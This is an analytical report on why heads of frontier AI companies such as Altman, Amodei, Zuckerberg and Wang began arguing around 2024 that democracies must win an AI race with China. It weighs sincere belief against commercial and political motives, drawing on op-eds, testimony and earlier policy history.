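# Why frontier AI company leaders began arguing in 2024 that democracies must win the AI race

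## What changed in 2024, and what could explain it?

In 2024, the heads of several leading American AI companies began to argue publicly that democracies must build the most advanced AI before authoritarian states, especially China. A year earlier, most of them had talked about dangers common to all countries and about international bodies to manage them. Observers disagree about why the emphasis changed, partly because the new argument was convenient for the people making it.

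Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, started the current AI boom when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is led by Dario Amodei. Demis Hassabis heads Google DeepMind, Mark Zuckerberg heads Meta, and Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. Nvidia, led by Jensen Huang, matters because it designs most of the chips the others use to train their models.

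Most of these firms are trying to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" and likens it to a "country of geniuses in a data center" (Fortune, 2026). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates of the date have since become much earlier. AGI matters for relations between states because it might help to build its own successors. If it did, a small lead could quickly widen into what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to dominate all rivals. People who expect this therefore care a great deal about who builds AGI first.

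Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running in parallel for weeks or months. The few firms that can make these chips are nearly all in the United States or friendly countries, so chips are the AI input that Washington can most easily withhold. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, and tightened these export controls in 2023 and 2024. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), the controls made Chinese AI development more expensive and less certain but did not stop it. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models with the H800, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with the American rules.

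### How the leaders spoke in 2023

In May 2023 Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. On 22 May Altman and his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts", referring to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. This international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. They also suggested a joint project under the major governments, or an agreed limit on how much AI capability could grow each year. On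 10 June Altman told a conference in Beijing by video link that "the stakes for global cooperation have never been higher", according to Bloomberg News' *OpenAI’s CEO Calls on China to Help Shape AI Safety Guidelines* (2023). He added that "China has some of the best AI talent in the world" and that making advanced AI safe would need the best minds from everywhere. He also called for international norms, drawn up through an inclusive process, and for ways to build trust that each side could verify, according to Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023). Representatives of Anthropic and Nvidia spoke at the same conference, according to ETCentric's *Altman Calls on China to Participate in Global AI Rulemaking*.

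In July 2024 Altman wrote in the *Washington Post* that the future of AI would belong either to the United States and its allies or to authoritarian powers, and that "there is no third option" (Ma 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms*). In October Amodei published an essay recommending an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would take the lead in powerful AI and restrict its rivals' supply of chips.

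The word "democratic" had taken on a new meaning. In May 2023, Altman and his colleagues wrote a post saying they wanted people around the world to decide "democratically" on the limits of AI. The post did not mention China or any other rival. By July 2024, Altman was using "democratic AI" to mean the AI of one group of countries, in opposition to another group.

The change was less abrupt than these quotations suggest. Altman had told the US Senate in May 2023 that companies should develop powerful AI with democratic values in mind and that American leadership mattered, though according to GeekWire he said so alongside proposals for licensing, testing and global coordination. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, identifies "AI nationalism" as a recurring theme in industry witnesses' testimony. The question is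 therefore why a point once made in passing, alongside calls for oversight, became the main argument. It was still the main argument in May 2025, when Altman, who in 2023 had asked senators for a federal agency to license powerful models, told them that a bright future depended on "an American-led version of AI", as Fortune (2025) reported.

This report calls the newer way of speaking "race rhetoric", meaning public argument that AI is a contest between democracies and autocracies that democracies must win. The term is not a judgment about whether the argument is true.

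### Why they said it, and whether it is right

People who write about race rhetoric often conflate why the leaders adopted it with whether they were right. Whether they were right depends on whether China is racing for AGI and whether trying to beat it would make anyone safer. Knowing the leaders' reasons does not settle this, because a chief executive can profit from saying something true or sincerely believe something false.

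Some critics argue against the entente strategy without relying on claims about Amodei's business motives. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from technology, calls the strategy a delusion and argues that it would damage American national security whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. Rendall and his co-authors argue that a race exposes the United States to three dangers: China might win it, the contest might set off a war, and both sides might lose control of the AI. They add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

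Other critics make both charges. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the US–China race as having begun as "a fiction" and notes that many of its prominent promoters stand to gain from it through investments and lighter regulation. Both claims may be true, but each needs its own evidence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* is more careful. Its author, Yi-Ling Liu, grants that some advocates are true believers with legitimate concerns, but argues that the race narrative misrepresents China's priorities, whatever its advocates' motives.

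If good evidence of a Chinese drive for AGI was available to Altman or Amodei in mid-2024, a sincere change of mind is easy to believe. If there was hardly any, it makes sense to look for other reasons, although people do sincerely believe things on thin evidence. Facts about China that came out in 2025 or 2026 bear on whether Altman and Amodei were right, but are much weaker evidence of why they spoke.

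### Four explanations

The most charitable explanation is that the leaders sincerely changed their minds. They may have come to believe that AGI was closer, that Chinese models were better, or that the cooperation of 2023 was hopeless. If so, their language should have shifted soon after the new evidence arrived. They should say much the same to colleagues and friends as to newspaper readers, and should be willing to give something up for the position. Where they disagree, it should be because they read the evidence differently, not because they sell different products. A leader might also have believed in the race since 2022 and only started to say so in 2024. That leader would be sincere without having changed their mind, and the timing would still need explaining.

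Critics' first explanation is commercial and regulatory interest. Frontier AI companies need chips, electricity, capital and permissive rules, and a government that fears losing to China may help with all of them. In GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, says Altman wants to "position the AI sector as a national champion", as every emerging technology industry does when it seeks public support. If this was the main cause, race rhetoric should cluster around bills, contracts and funding rounds, and it should come with requests. Leaders should also disagree where their business interests differ. Export controls are a good test because they take customers away from chip sellers but hold back model developers' Chinese competitors. Transformer reports that Amodei has called for tighter controls, and that Nvidia called them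 "misguided". Anthropic's and Nvidia's positions each suit their own business, as one would expect if they were acting from interest. But this is only weak evidence that they are, since Amodei would presumably say the same thing if he were sincere.

Company leaders may have been adapting their language to Washington. This explanation is easy to confuse with commercial interest, but it concerns how leaders phrase their requests rather than what they ask for. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer that it is an "open secret" in the capital that you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. A leader who had noticed this would talk about China to American officials whether the subject was data centres, copyright or safety testing, and would talk about something else in Beijing. If leaders were adapting in this way, one would expect their language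 to change with elections and personnel, and rival companies to sound alike even when they wanted different things. The comments that companies sent the Trump administration in 2025 on its AI Action Plan show some sign of this similarity. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds national-security framing across the industry's submissions: OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", while Google wrote more blandly of a "global AI competition". But the government had asked for those comments, and companies tend to answer an official request in official language, so the submissions are poor evidence of what anyone was thinking a year before.

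The last possible explanation is that particular essays influenced the leaders. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay arguing that AGI was near, that it would be militarily decisive and that the free world had to have it first. Others were calling for a national AGI project led or backed by the government, usually comparing it to the Manhattan Project. If such writings were the main cause, leaders should have changed their language only after reading them, and their speeches should contain the essays' particular ideas as well as the general worry about China that was common in Washington long before 2024. Unlike the other three explanations, this one is incomplete, because an essay might have sincerely persuaded a leader or might only have supplied good lines to one who wanted them for other reasons.

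| Main cause | When the language appears | Private speech | Costs | Leaders with different interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere update | Soon after new evidence about AGI or China | Matches public speech | Leaders give up money or freedom of action for the position | Differ according to what they believe |
| Commercial and regulatory interest | Around bills, contracts and funding rounds | Dwells on what the company stands to gain | Leaders accept none that the business would not repay | Support opposite policies, each to its own benefit |
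| Adaptation to Washington | After elections and shifts in official priorities | Varies with the audience | Few; leaders drop the position when official opinion turns | Use the same words for different requests |
| Influence of essays | After publication, from June 2024 | Contains the essays' ideas | Real if the essay persuaded; none if it only supplied wording | Differ according to who read and accepted the essays |

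Several of these explanations could be true of the same person. Amodei could believe in the entente strategy, know that it benefits Anthropic, and describe it in the words that officials like best. Motives also influence one another. People find it easier to believe what benefits them, and someone who already believed that AGI would decide the balance of power had more reason than most to start a company to build it. Calling any one factor the main cause is therefore a claim about what would have happened without it. In Altman's case, the question is whether he would still have published his July 2024 op-ed if there had been no pending legislation and no need for federal help with electricity.

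The timing of Altman's op-ed is less helpful than one would hope in choosing between the four explanations, because it fits at least three of them. The op-ed came out the month after Aschenbrenner's essay, while California's legislature was considering a bill to require safety testing of powerful models. It also came out days after Kamala Harris entered the presidential race, which GZERO Media suggested might explain why Altman was making concrete proposals at that time. Earlier statements are more useful, because a leader who used race rhetoric before June 2024 did not get it from Aschenbrenner's published essay.

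Private remarks would better show whether leaders believe the argument or are using it to sell something, but few are on record, and most of those were made public by people with their own reasons to repeat them. Remarks to colleagues, or to people with no control over money or rules, are better evidence than remarks to officials in closed meetings, where a leader may still be selling something.

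The last of the four kinds of evidence, costly signals, is probably the best. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines these as statements or actions that would hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if they backed down or failed to follow through. It distinguishes four types: public commitments that are embarrassing to break, money spent at the outset, obligations that fall due later, and upfront spending that may be earned back. A costly signal is good evidence of belief only if a leader who did not believe the argument would be unwilling to send it. An op-ed fails this test because a leader gives up almost nothing by writing one. A giant data centre is expensive but also fails, since a leader with no interest in China would want one just as much. Anthropic's support for export controls does only slightly better, because the burden falls first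 on Nvidia and on Chinese rivals. It would be much stronger evidence if a company turned away paying customers because of who owned them, asked for rules that slowed its own work, or held to its position on China after Washington had stopped rewarding it.

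## Which leaders took up the argument in 2024, and which held back?

Altman and Amodei took up race rhetoric more fully than any other heads of frontier AI companies in 2024. Mark Zuckerberg cited the threat from China to defend publishing Meta's models. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI supplied training data to the leading developers, had been warning of an "AI war" since about the end of 2022. Google followed in early 2025, as did Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, publicly argued against treating AI as a race. Little is on record about where Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever stood.

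### Altman's op-ed of July 2024

The *Washington Post* published Altman's op-ed, "Who will control the future of AI?", online on 25 July 2024. He had previewed it by phone the day before. According to Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*, he said that the democratic world needed "to win here" and that neither the White House nor Congress was taking the subject seriously enough.

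Altman described two futures, and said AI's benefits would spread widely only in the one led by the United States and its allies. In the other, hostile governments and movements would use AI to strengthen their own power. Ma reports that Altman supported this warning by citing Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race would rule the world, and China's plan to lead in AI by 2030. Altman warned that an authoritarian state that took the lead would tightly control the scientific, medical and educational benefits, make American and other companies hand over their users' data, and build new cyberweapons.

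This choice combines the question of which countries lead in AI with that of how widely its benefits spread. A democracy could lead while a handful of its companies kept most of the gains, and Zuckerberg had warned against that kind of concentration two days earlier. Altman also left out the joint project and the agreed limit on AI's growth that he had suggested in May 2023, without saying what had ruled them out. Neither future covers a democracy that builds the most powerful AI first and then loses control of it, although he had signed a statement about the risk of extinction fourteen months earlier.

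He then made four requests. One was for American companies and the government to develop defences that would stop hackers from stealing training data and model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run a copy of a model. Another was for policymakers to help build far more data centres and power plants. He compared this to the early laying of fibre-optic and coaxial cable, which he credited with decades of American leadership in digital technology. He told Axios that state governments also had to do more, and added water and manufacturing to the list of infrastructure needs.

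Altman's third request was for "commercial diplomacy". He wanted the United States to clarify how it would apply its export controls and foreign investment rules as other countries built data centres, and he wanted rules on which chips, training data and code those data centres could hold. This was not a call for tougher export controls. A company that hopes to build abroad needs to know the rules, whether or not it wants them to be strict.

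The last request, on global governance, shows most clearly how Altman's ideas had changed since 2023. He recalled that he had spoken of something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI, an authority that would have had power over OpenAI itself, but he now presented it as one possible model among several. Another was ICANN, which the US government set up in 1998 to coordinate the internet's names and addresses. The nuclear agency can inspect its members, who include Russia and China, while ICANN has no power to inspect a company's products or stop their release. By July 2024 global governance was one of the jobs of what Altman called a "U.S.-led global coalition".

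Elsewhere in the op-ed, however, he wrote that setting norms for AI would require engaging with China and keeping up a dialogue. He also suggested linking the public AI safety institutes that Britain, Japan and other countries were setting up to test models, and creating a fund to help countries that accepted democratic rules for AI expand their computing capacity. His claim that "there is no third option" was therefore about who should lead, and it did not rule out negotiating with the side that lost.

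Three of the four requests would have benefited OpenAI by giving it help with security, help with electricity and construction, and predictable rules for building overseas. The fourth, on governance, was the vaguest and the only one that might have constrained the company. GZERO Media judged that the argument was not new but the proposals were more detailed than before, and it detected an undertone that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself.

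### What Altman had said in May

On 7 May 2024, eleven weeks before the op-ed, Altman answered questions at an online event of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The transcript, Brookings' *Shifting Geopolitics in the Age of AI* (2024), contains nearly everything he would ask for in July. He said OpenAI was clearly on the side of the United States and its allies. He wanted a US-led coalition to shape where AI data centres were built, though a "fairly broadly inclusive one", because he thought the rest of the world would resent an attempt to keep all the data centres in America. He named energy and construction as the hardest bottlenecks, by then harder than chips, and wanted the government to speed up permits. He also said he spent a lot of his time on the danger that adversaries would steal OpenAI's work.

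His tone was quite different, though. He described a conflict between "geopolitical realities" and the aim of benefiting all of humanity, including people whose governments Americans dislike. He said OpenAI's staff debated this all the time and had no answer. The hard cases he gave were where the company should be willing to run data centres and which countries it should refuse to serve. In July he described no such conflict, because he now presented a victory for the coalition as the way everyone would benefit.

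He was also more hopeful about China in May. He expected many disagreements with the Chinese government, but he thought both sides wanted to reduce catastrophic risk and that Americans should "try really hard" to reach agreement on the most important safety issues. He imagined countries building their own data centres while following "rules of the club" for the worst potential harms, much as they already did for nuclear material and synthetic biology.

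Some of the difference comes from the occasion. The moderators had chosen geopolitics as the subject, and Altman, facing an audience of foreign-policy specialists, kept apologising for his lack of expertise. He stressed that the coalition was his own idea and not OpenAI's official view. People also hedge more in live conversation than in an op-ed. Even so, the comparison shows that Altman moved from the cooperative appeals of June 2023 to a US-led coalition before 7 May 2024, before Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June. The claim that the world had only two options came between May and July. Events in those eleven weeks could explain the op-ed's starkness, but not the coalition or the request for energy, which came earlier.

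### Amodei, from a podcast to the *Wall Street Journal*

Amodei published his version later. He discussed competition between the United States and China on a podcast of 29 August 2024 with Smith and Torenberg (2024), *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on AI's Moat, Risk, and SB 1047*, and set out the entente strategy in October in *Machines of Loving Grace*. That essay is mainly about the good that powerful AI might do for health, the mind and poor countries, and it discusses rivalry between states only in the fourth of its five main sections. Amodei called the strategy his "current guess".

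Three months later, the argument was in the headline of a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed. In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, published on 6 January, Amodei and Pottinger (2025) addressed the incoming administration and called for strong export controls. Matt Pottinger had been deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term. The two men forecast that by 2027 AI would probably surpass Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering. In a passage read out on *AI Diffusion Framework*, a podcast from the Washington think tank CSIS, they added that the first nations to build powerful AI would gain a strategic advantage over its development.

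Trump was elected in November, between the essay and the op-ed, and his election surely influenced whom Amodei chose to write the op-ed with and whom he addressed. But it can't explain his main request, because in October he had already proposed blocking or delaying rivals' access to chips. He kept making the argument after DeepSeek released R1 in January, and discussed how chip controls should change in response with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about Chinese technology policy. At the international AI summit in Paris that February, Anthropic listed three subjects that the next summit should focus on. The first was the need for democracies to keep the lead, followed by the risks of AI and its effects on the economy.

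### Zuckerberg's case for giving models away

Zuckerberg published his open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, on 23 July 2024, the day before Altman spoke to Axios, to accompany a new version of Meta's Llama model. Llama was an open-weight model, so anyone could download its trained parameters, run it and modify it. Zuckerberg gave several reasons for this policy. Shibu (2024) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing* that he put great weight on his experience of building Meta's services on a platform that Apple controlled, and did not want to depend on a competitor again. China was also among his reasons, but it was not the main one.

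Zuckerberg addressed China because critics said that publishing a frontier model gave it to Beijing. He replied that China would get such models anyway, since its spies were good, a model would fit on a thumb drive, and most technology companies could not stop them. He argued that a world of closed models would therefore leave the best AI with a few big companies and America's adversaries, while universities, start-ups and small businesses went without. He also thought that closed development made the United States less likely to lead. He wanted leading American companies to keep their models open while working closely with the government and its allies.

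Zuckerberg and Altman drew opposite conclusions in the same week from the same worry, that China would try to steal American models. Altman wanted the government to help guard them, while Zuckerberg thought guarding them was mostly futile. Their disagreement was a factual one, about how well a company can protect a file from a determined state. But Zuckerberg's argument for publishing models works only if theft is nearly certain and quick. A published model reaches every Chinese company on the day of its release, whereas a stolen one may arrive late or reach only the thief.

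He still used China to argue for openness two years later, but for a different reason. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) described a 6,500-word essay from August 2026 in which he presented American open models as the answer to increasingly strong Chinese ones from DeepSeek and Moonshot. He was now worried that everyone else would use China's models, whereas in 2024 he had been explaining why it did not matter if China used Meta's. He opposed restricting access to the Chinese models and asked Washington to remove the hurdles that American developers faced, including on training data. His conclusion stayed the same even though the threat had changed completely, which suggests that fear of China was never what led him to it. He may still have been sincere, since someone who favours open models for other reasons will naturally pick up new arguments for them. Meta was less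 consistent in practice, as Nolan also reports that it had mixed open and proprietary releases over the previous year.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, supported open models, as did the company's chief executive, but he argued for them without appealing to competition with a rival country. When DeepSeek's success alarmed American commentators in January 2025, he wrote on social media that people who thought China was overtaking the United States were misreading it, and that open models were overtaking proprietary ones.

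### Wang and Microsoft

Wang already held this view before 2024. In *The AI War and How to Win It*, an essay on his Substack, alexw, he asked whether authoritarianism would prevail over democracy. The essay has no clear date, but he mentioned an AI system from November 2022 and described GPT-3 as the leading American language model, which places it around the end of that year. He was more concerned with weapons than with AGI. He wanted the Pentagon to shift a quarter of its budget to AI-enabled capabilities by 2032, and called "data supremacy" an absolute requirement for winning.

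On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* telling the new president that "America must win the AI war". In the accompanying letter, which Scale AI published, he asked for five things:

- much higher government spending on AI, with less of it going to algorithms and more to computing power and data;
- a task force to review regulations that affect the AI workforce;
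- federal agencies that are ready to use AI by 2027;
- an aggressive energy plan within the first hundred days;
- a review of where existing rules already cover AI, together with federal standards for testing advanced models.

Wang argued that the government put about 90% of its AI investment into algorithms, while leading technology companies spent roughly 60% on computing power, 30% on data and 10% on algorithms. Scale AI sold data, so it stood to gain if the government copied the companies' spending split.

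His account of China's progress changed more than his recommendations did. In the earlier essay, he said Chinese language models were at most a year behind American ones. In the letter, he said they had been more than a year behind in 2023 and had since closed the gap. Both statements could be true, because OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. But he was equally alarmed in both pieces, so he was probably not responding to new measurements of Chinese progress.

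Albergotti (2025), in *Scale AI CEO to Trump*, asked Wang about safety. Wang said that the country should set the right standards and avoid major harms, but that "leadership is the number one goal". He said he bought the advertisement that week because the new administration wanted to move fast and was inviting ideas from industry, and "they're listening". That explains his timing, but gives little indication of why he believed what the advertisement said. Albergotti thought it a huge mistake to dismiss such proposals as self-interested hype. Wang's record gives that view some support, since he had been making much the same argument for about two years, including under the previous administration.

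Microsoft's Brad Smith set out his position in *The Golden Opportunity for American AI*, an essay published on 3 January 2025. Microsoft expected to spend about $80 billion that financial year on data centres for AI. Smith feared that China would offer developing countries subsidised chips and data centres, and that countries which built on Chinese technology would remain dependent on it. He thought the United States should get its own AI to those countries first. He asked for more public research, training in AI skills, and export rules that protected sensitive technology while letting American companies supply friendly countries quickly.

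Smith, the president of a company that rents out computing power worldwide, described the race as a competition for customers. His argument could have applied equally to telephone networks. Three days later, Amodei wrote about which countries would hold an unprecedented kind of power within a few years.

### Leaders who said something else

Suleyman dissented most clearly. At the Aspen Ideas Festival in June 2024 he said that if Americans assumed a new Cold War with China they would get one, because each side would arm itself out of fear of the other. He wanted the United States to look for ways to cooperate while recognising that the two countries had different values. He had earlier supported using American power over chips, telling the *Financial Times* in September 2023 that Washington should let Nvidia sell its chips only to buyers who promised to use AI safely and ethically. Like Amodei,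 he saw chips as a source of leverage, but he wanted to use that leverage to set a common standard of conduct.

Hassabis had also favoured international bodies. In October 2023 he told the *Guardian* that oversight of AI could start with something like the UN's climate panel, and might later include an international research centre for AI safety and perhaps an equivalent of the nuclear agency. In 2024 he drew public attention mainly for science, and in October he shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures. His view of Altman's argument is unknown.

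Google adopted the language on 4 February 2025. In a company blog post, Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika described a global competition for leadership in AI and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development", guided by freedom, equality and respect for human rights. The post introduced revised AI principles that no longer included Google's promise not to build weapons. By then Altman's op-ed was six months old, Trump was back in office and DeepSeek had released R1. The post shows when Google took up race rhetoric, but it is weaker evidence of when Hassabis himself came to agree, since he might have held the view for years or accepted the wording as part of a corporate decision.

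Musk's view is harder to determine. In July 2023, after visiting China, he said that its government was interested in a cooperative international framework for regulating AI. His main public quarrel in 2024 was with OpenAI, which he sued for abandoning its founding purpose of benefiting humanity. In August 2024 he supported California's safety-testing bill. These positions are all compatible with wanting America to win, so they don't show what he thought about the race. He also had commercial reasons to be tactful about China, because Tesla builds many of its cars in Shanghai.

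Sutskever signed OpenAI's 2023 proposal for an international authority. He left the company in May 2024 and announced Safe Superintelligence a month later, with a short statement about building a single product and protecting the work from short-term commercial pressure. He did not mention China or democracy, but this is weak evidence of his views, since founders rarely discuss foreign policy when announcing a start-up.

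### One rival, many policies

| Date | Speaker and venue | How the speaker used the rivalry | What the speaker wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May 2024 | Altman, Brookings event | The US should lead an inclusive coalition; China shares an interest in avoiding catastrophe | Faster permits, more energy, agreement with China on the gravest risks |
| June 2024 | Suleyman, Aspen Ideas Festival | Expecting a new Cold War will bring one about | Cooperation with China despite different values |
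| 23 July 2024 | Zuckerberg, open letter | China will steal closed models anyway | Freedom to publish model weights |
| 24–25 July 2024 | Altman, Axios interview and *Washington Post* op-ed | Democratic or authoritarian AI, with no third option | Security, infrastructure, clear export rules, global norms |
| October 2024 | Amodei, essay | Democracies need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives | A coalition that restricts rivals' chips and shares benefits |
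| 3 January 2025 | Brad Smith, Microsoft essay | China may win over other countries' users | Research, training, quick exports to friendly countries |
| 6 January 2025 | Amodei and Pottinger, *Wall Street Journal* | China is trying to catch up | Strong export controls |
| 21 January 2025 | Wang, *Washington Post* advertisement | America is in an "AI war" | Spending on data and computing power, energy, AI in government |
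| 4 February 2025 | Hassabis and Manyika, Google blog | Democracies should lead in AI | Cooperation among companies and governments with shared values |

Nearly everyone in the table who invoked the rivalry wanted democracies, or simply America, to come out ahead, but they disagreed about almost everything that should follow. They disagreed most about export controls. Amodei wanted them strong, Altman wanted them clear, and Brad Smith wanted them loose enough for companies to supply friendly countries. Transformer reports that the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, also opposed tighter controls. On funding, Wang wanted the government to outspend China's, whereas Altman had said in May that he hoped private companies would pay for most of the new infrastructure, though he didn't object to public funding.

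They could disagree so widely because "winning" meant different things to them. Amodei expected the race to end when somebody built powerful AI, so every advanced chip sold to China would bring a rival closer to building it. Brad Smith described a contest over whose technology the world uses, in which refusing to sell chips and computing power abroad would send customers to rivals. A person could sincerely hold either view, but each man's view also suited his company, as with Anthropic and Nvidia.

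Comparing two leaders at Microsoft partly avoids this problem. Suleyman warned against a Cold War in June 2024, and in January 2025 Brad Smith wrote about beating China to foreign markets. Microsoft's commercial interests hardly changed in those seven months, so they cannot fully explain the difference. The two men may have disagreed, but Trump had also won the election in the meantime, and Smith, unlike Suleyman, dealt with governments as part of his job.

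## Had technology leaders made the argument before 2024?

American technology executives had been warning Washington about Chinese AI since 2017, and Altman was reportedly one of the first. Most of the early public warnings were about markets or weapons, and few came from people trying to build AGI. This history helps show whether the leaders changed their beliefs in 2024 or only began addressing a different audience.

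### China's plan and the American reaction

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's leading AI power by 2030. CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* calls this goal aspirational. The planners wanted China to "firmly seize the strategic initiative" in a new stage of international competition, according to a passage quoted in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They hoped for a domestic industry worth $150 billion by 2030 and thought a lack of high-end chips was one reason China lagged.

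Americans could reasonably conclude from the plan that the Chinese government wanted to lead in AI. The plan was much weaker evidence of a race to AGI, since its target was for the size of the AI industry. But people in American technology and defence circles reacted immediately. Transformer cites a sponsored article in the *Atlantic* by CSIS and Booz Allen, a consultancy that works for the Pentagon. The article described a contest at least as consequential as the space race. In 2018 Kai-Fu Lee, who had run Google's business in China, published *AI Superpowers*, a book about the two countries' competition.

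Zuckerberg also warned about Chinese competition in 2018, when senators questioned him about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He called Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat" and said that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors that worked under different rules. Two years earlier, he had jogged around Tiananmen Square while trying to win over the Chinese government. His 2018 warning was about losing ground to foreign competitors, and he gave it while Congress was considering whether to regulate his company.

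Government officials were making similar arguments. In 2019 Mark Esper, the defence secretary, cited China's ambitions when he urged technology companies to work with the military on AI. Leaders of companies that already did so have also pointed to competition with China. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, has said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia will. Alexandr Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States.

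*When the Chips are Down* (2026), a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how the technology industry has used the idea of a race with China. It links that idea to a wide range of policies, including export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Liu based much of her Transformer article on the paper, and Hashim edits Transformer, so the two are effectively one source.

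The pattern they describe is easier to establish than its cause. Large companies want something from the government in almost any year, so almost any warning they give about China will come at around the same time as a request. The timing is more suspicious when the warning has little to do with the subject being discussed, as in a hearing about Facebook's handling of personal data.

### Eric Schmidt's part

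Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, did much to turn this worry into policy. He chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. Transformer describes its members as mostly industry insiders. In its 2021 final report, the commission warned that the United States was not sufficiently prepared and that China's plans, resources and progress "should concern all Americans". It recommended more federal money for AI research, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI providers, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment.

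The commission also gave the future of democracy as a reason for this spending. A year earlier, in March 2020, it had used a related word in a different sense when it proposed a publicly funded research infrastructure in the name of "democratizing" access to AI research, as *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* recounts. Altman's use of "democratic" shifted in a similar way between 2023 and 2024, but the commission had used both meanings by 2021.

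Schmidt had not always regarded China as a rival. The Wire China's *The Bridge Builder* (2022) reports that when he ran Google, he thought both countries would gain if American internet companies operated in China, and he wanted Google to stay even after a major cyberattack on it in 2009. The article found it unclear why he later turned so fully to the subject of rivalry with China, although China's published goals seemed to have affected him greatly. He pointed to its aim of dominating AI, quantum computing and robotics. This is consistent with a sincere change of mind, since his position changed a good deal and he could cite public evidence for the change. In the journal *Daedalus*, Schmidt (2022) wrote that AI promised "tremendous economic and strategic advantages" to those who exploited it, at a time of growing rivalry with China and Russia.

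Some scholars go further and say that Schmidt and people like him, who were technologists, company executives and government advisers all at once, largely built the idea of a US–China AI race between 2015 and 2023. On this account, the idea did not come from the usual bureaucratic process or from ordinary lobbying. Schmidt could shape officials' beliefs because AI was hard to understand, had uses in almost every field, and might not develop as predicted. Most of the people who understood it worked for private companies, so officials who wanted to know what AI would mean for national security had to ask someone from the industry, and Schmidt could describe a specialised technology as a contest for national survival that required enormous public investment.

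*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of academic and policy writing, attributes the narrative mainly to state actors and policy pundits. According to the review, they saw that AI had both civilian and military uses and came to treat it as central to national security and ideological competition.

The timing gives some support to the second account. China's plan and the *Atlantic* article came before Schmidt's commission, and Congress was presumably already worried about AI and national security when it set the commission up. Schmidt's influence is clearer in the policies that followed. The export controls of October 2022 came the year after the commission recommended tighter limits on chipmaking equipment. Transformer, citing *WIRED*, traces the restrictions to a small group of officials that included Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission. So by the time OpenAI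 released ChatGPT, Washington had adopted the policy that Amodei would later make central to his entente strategy.

### What people were saying in 2023

The argument changed after ChatGPT made AGI seem much closer. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) says American claims of a race to AGI began after ChatGPT's release, and calls them powerful but misleading. According to Transformer, three ideas spread through American policy circles at this time: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that it would bring a decisive strategic advantage.

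In a June 2023 essay against AI safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". His venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, backs technology start-ups, so he had a financial reason to oppose rules that might slow them down. By March 2024 he was worried about AGI in particular. Fortune (2024) reported his complaint that American AI labs had very poor security, and compared the danger to the Soviet theft of nuclear secrets from the Manhattan Project. Four months later, Altman asked for better protection against theft.

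Others were already framing AI as a moral contest between political systems. On 13 June 2023, Geoffrey Cain, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told a Senate subcommittee that China had used AI to build a terrifying surveillance state with help from American business elites. His written testimony was titled *America, the Vanguard of Democracy, Must Stand Up to China's AI Totalitarianism* (Cain, 2023). The Biden administration was also trying to build a coalition of democracies against what it called digital authoritarianism.

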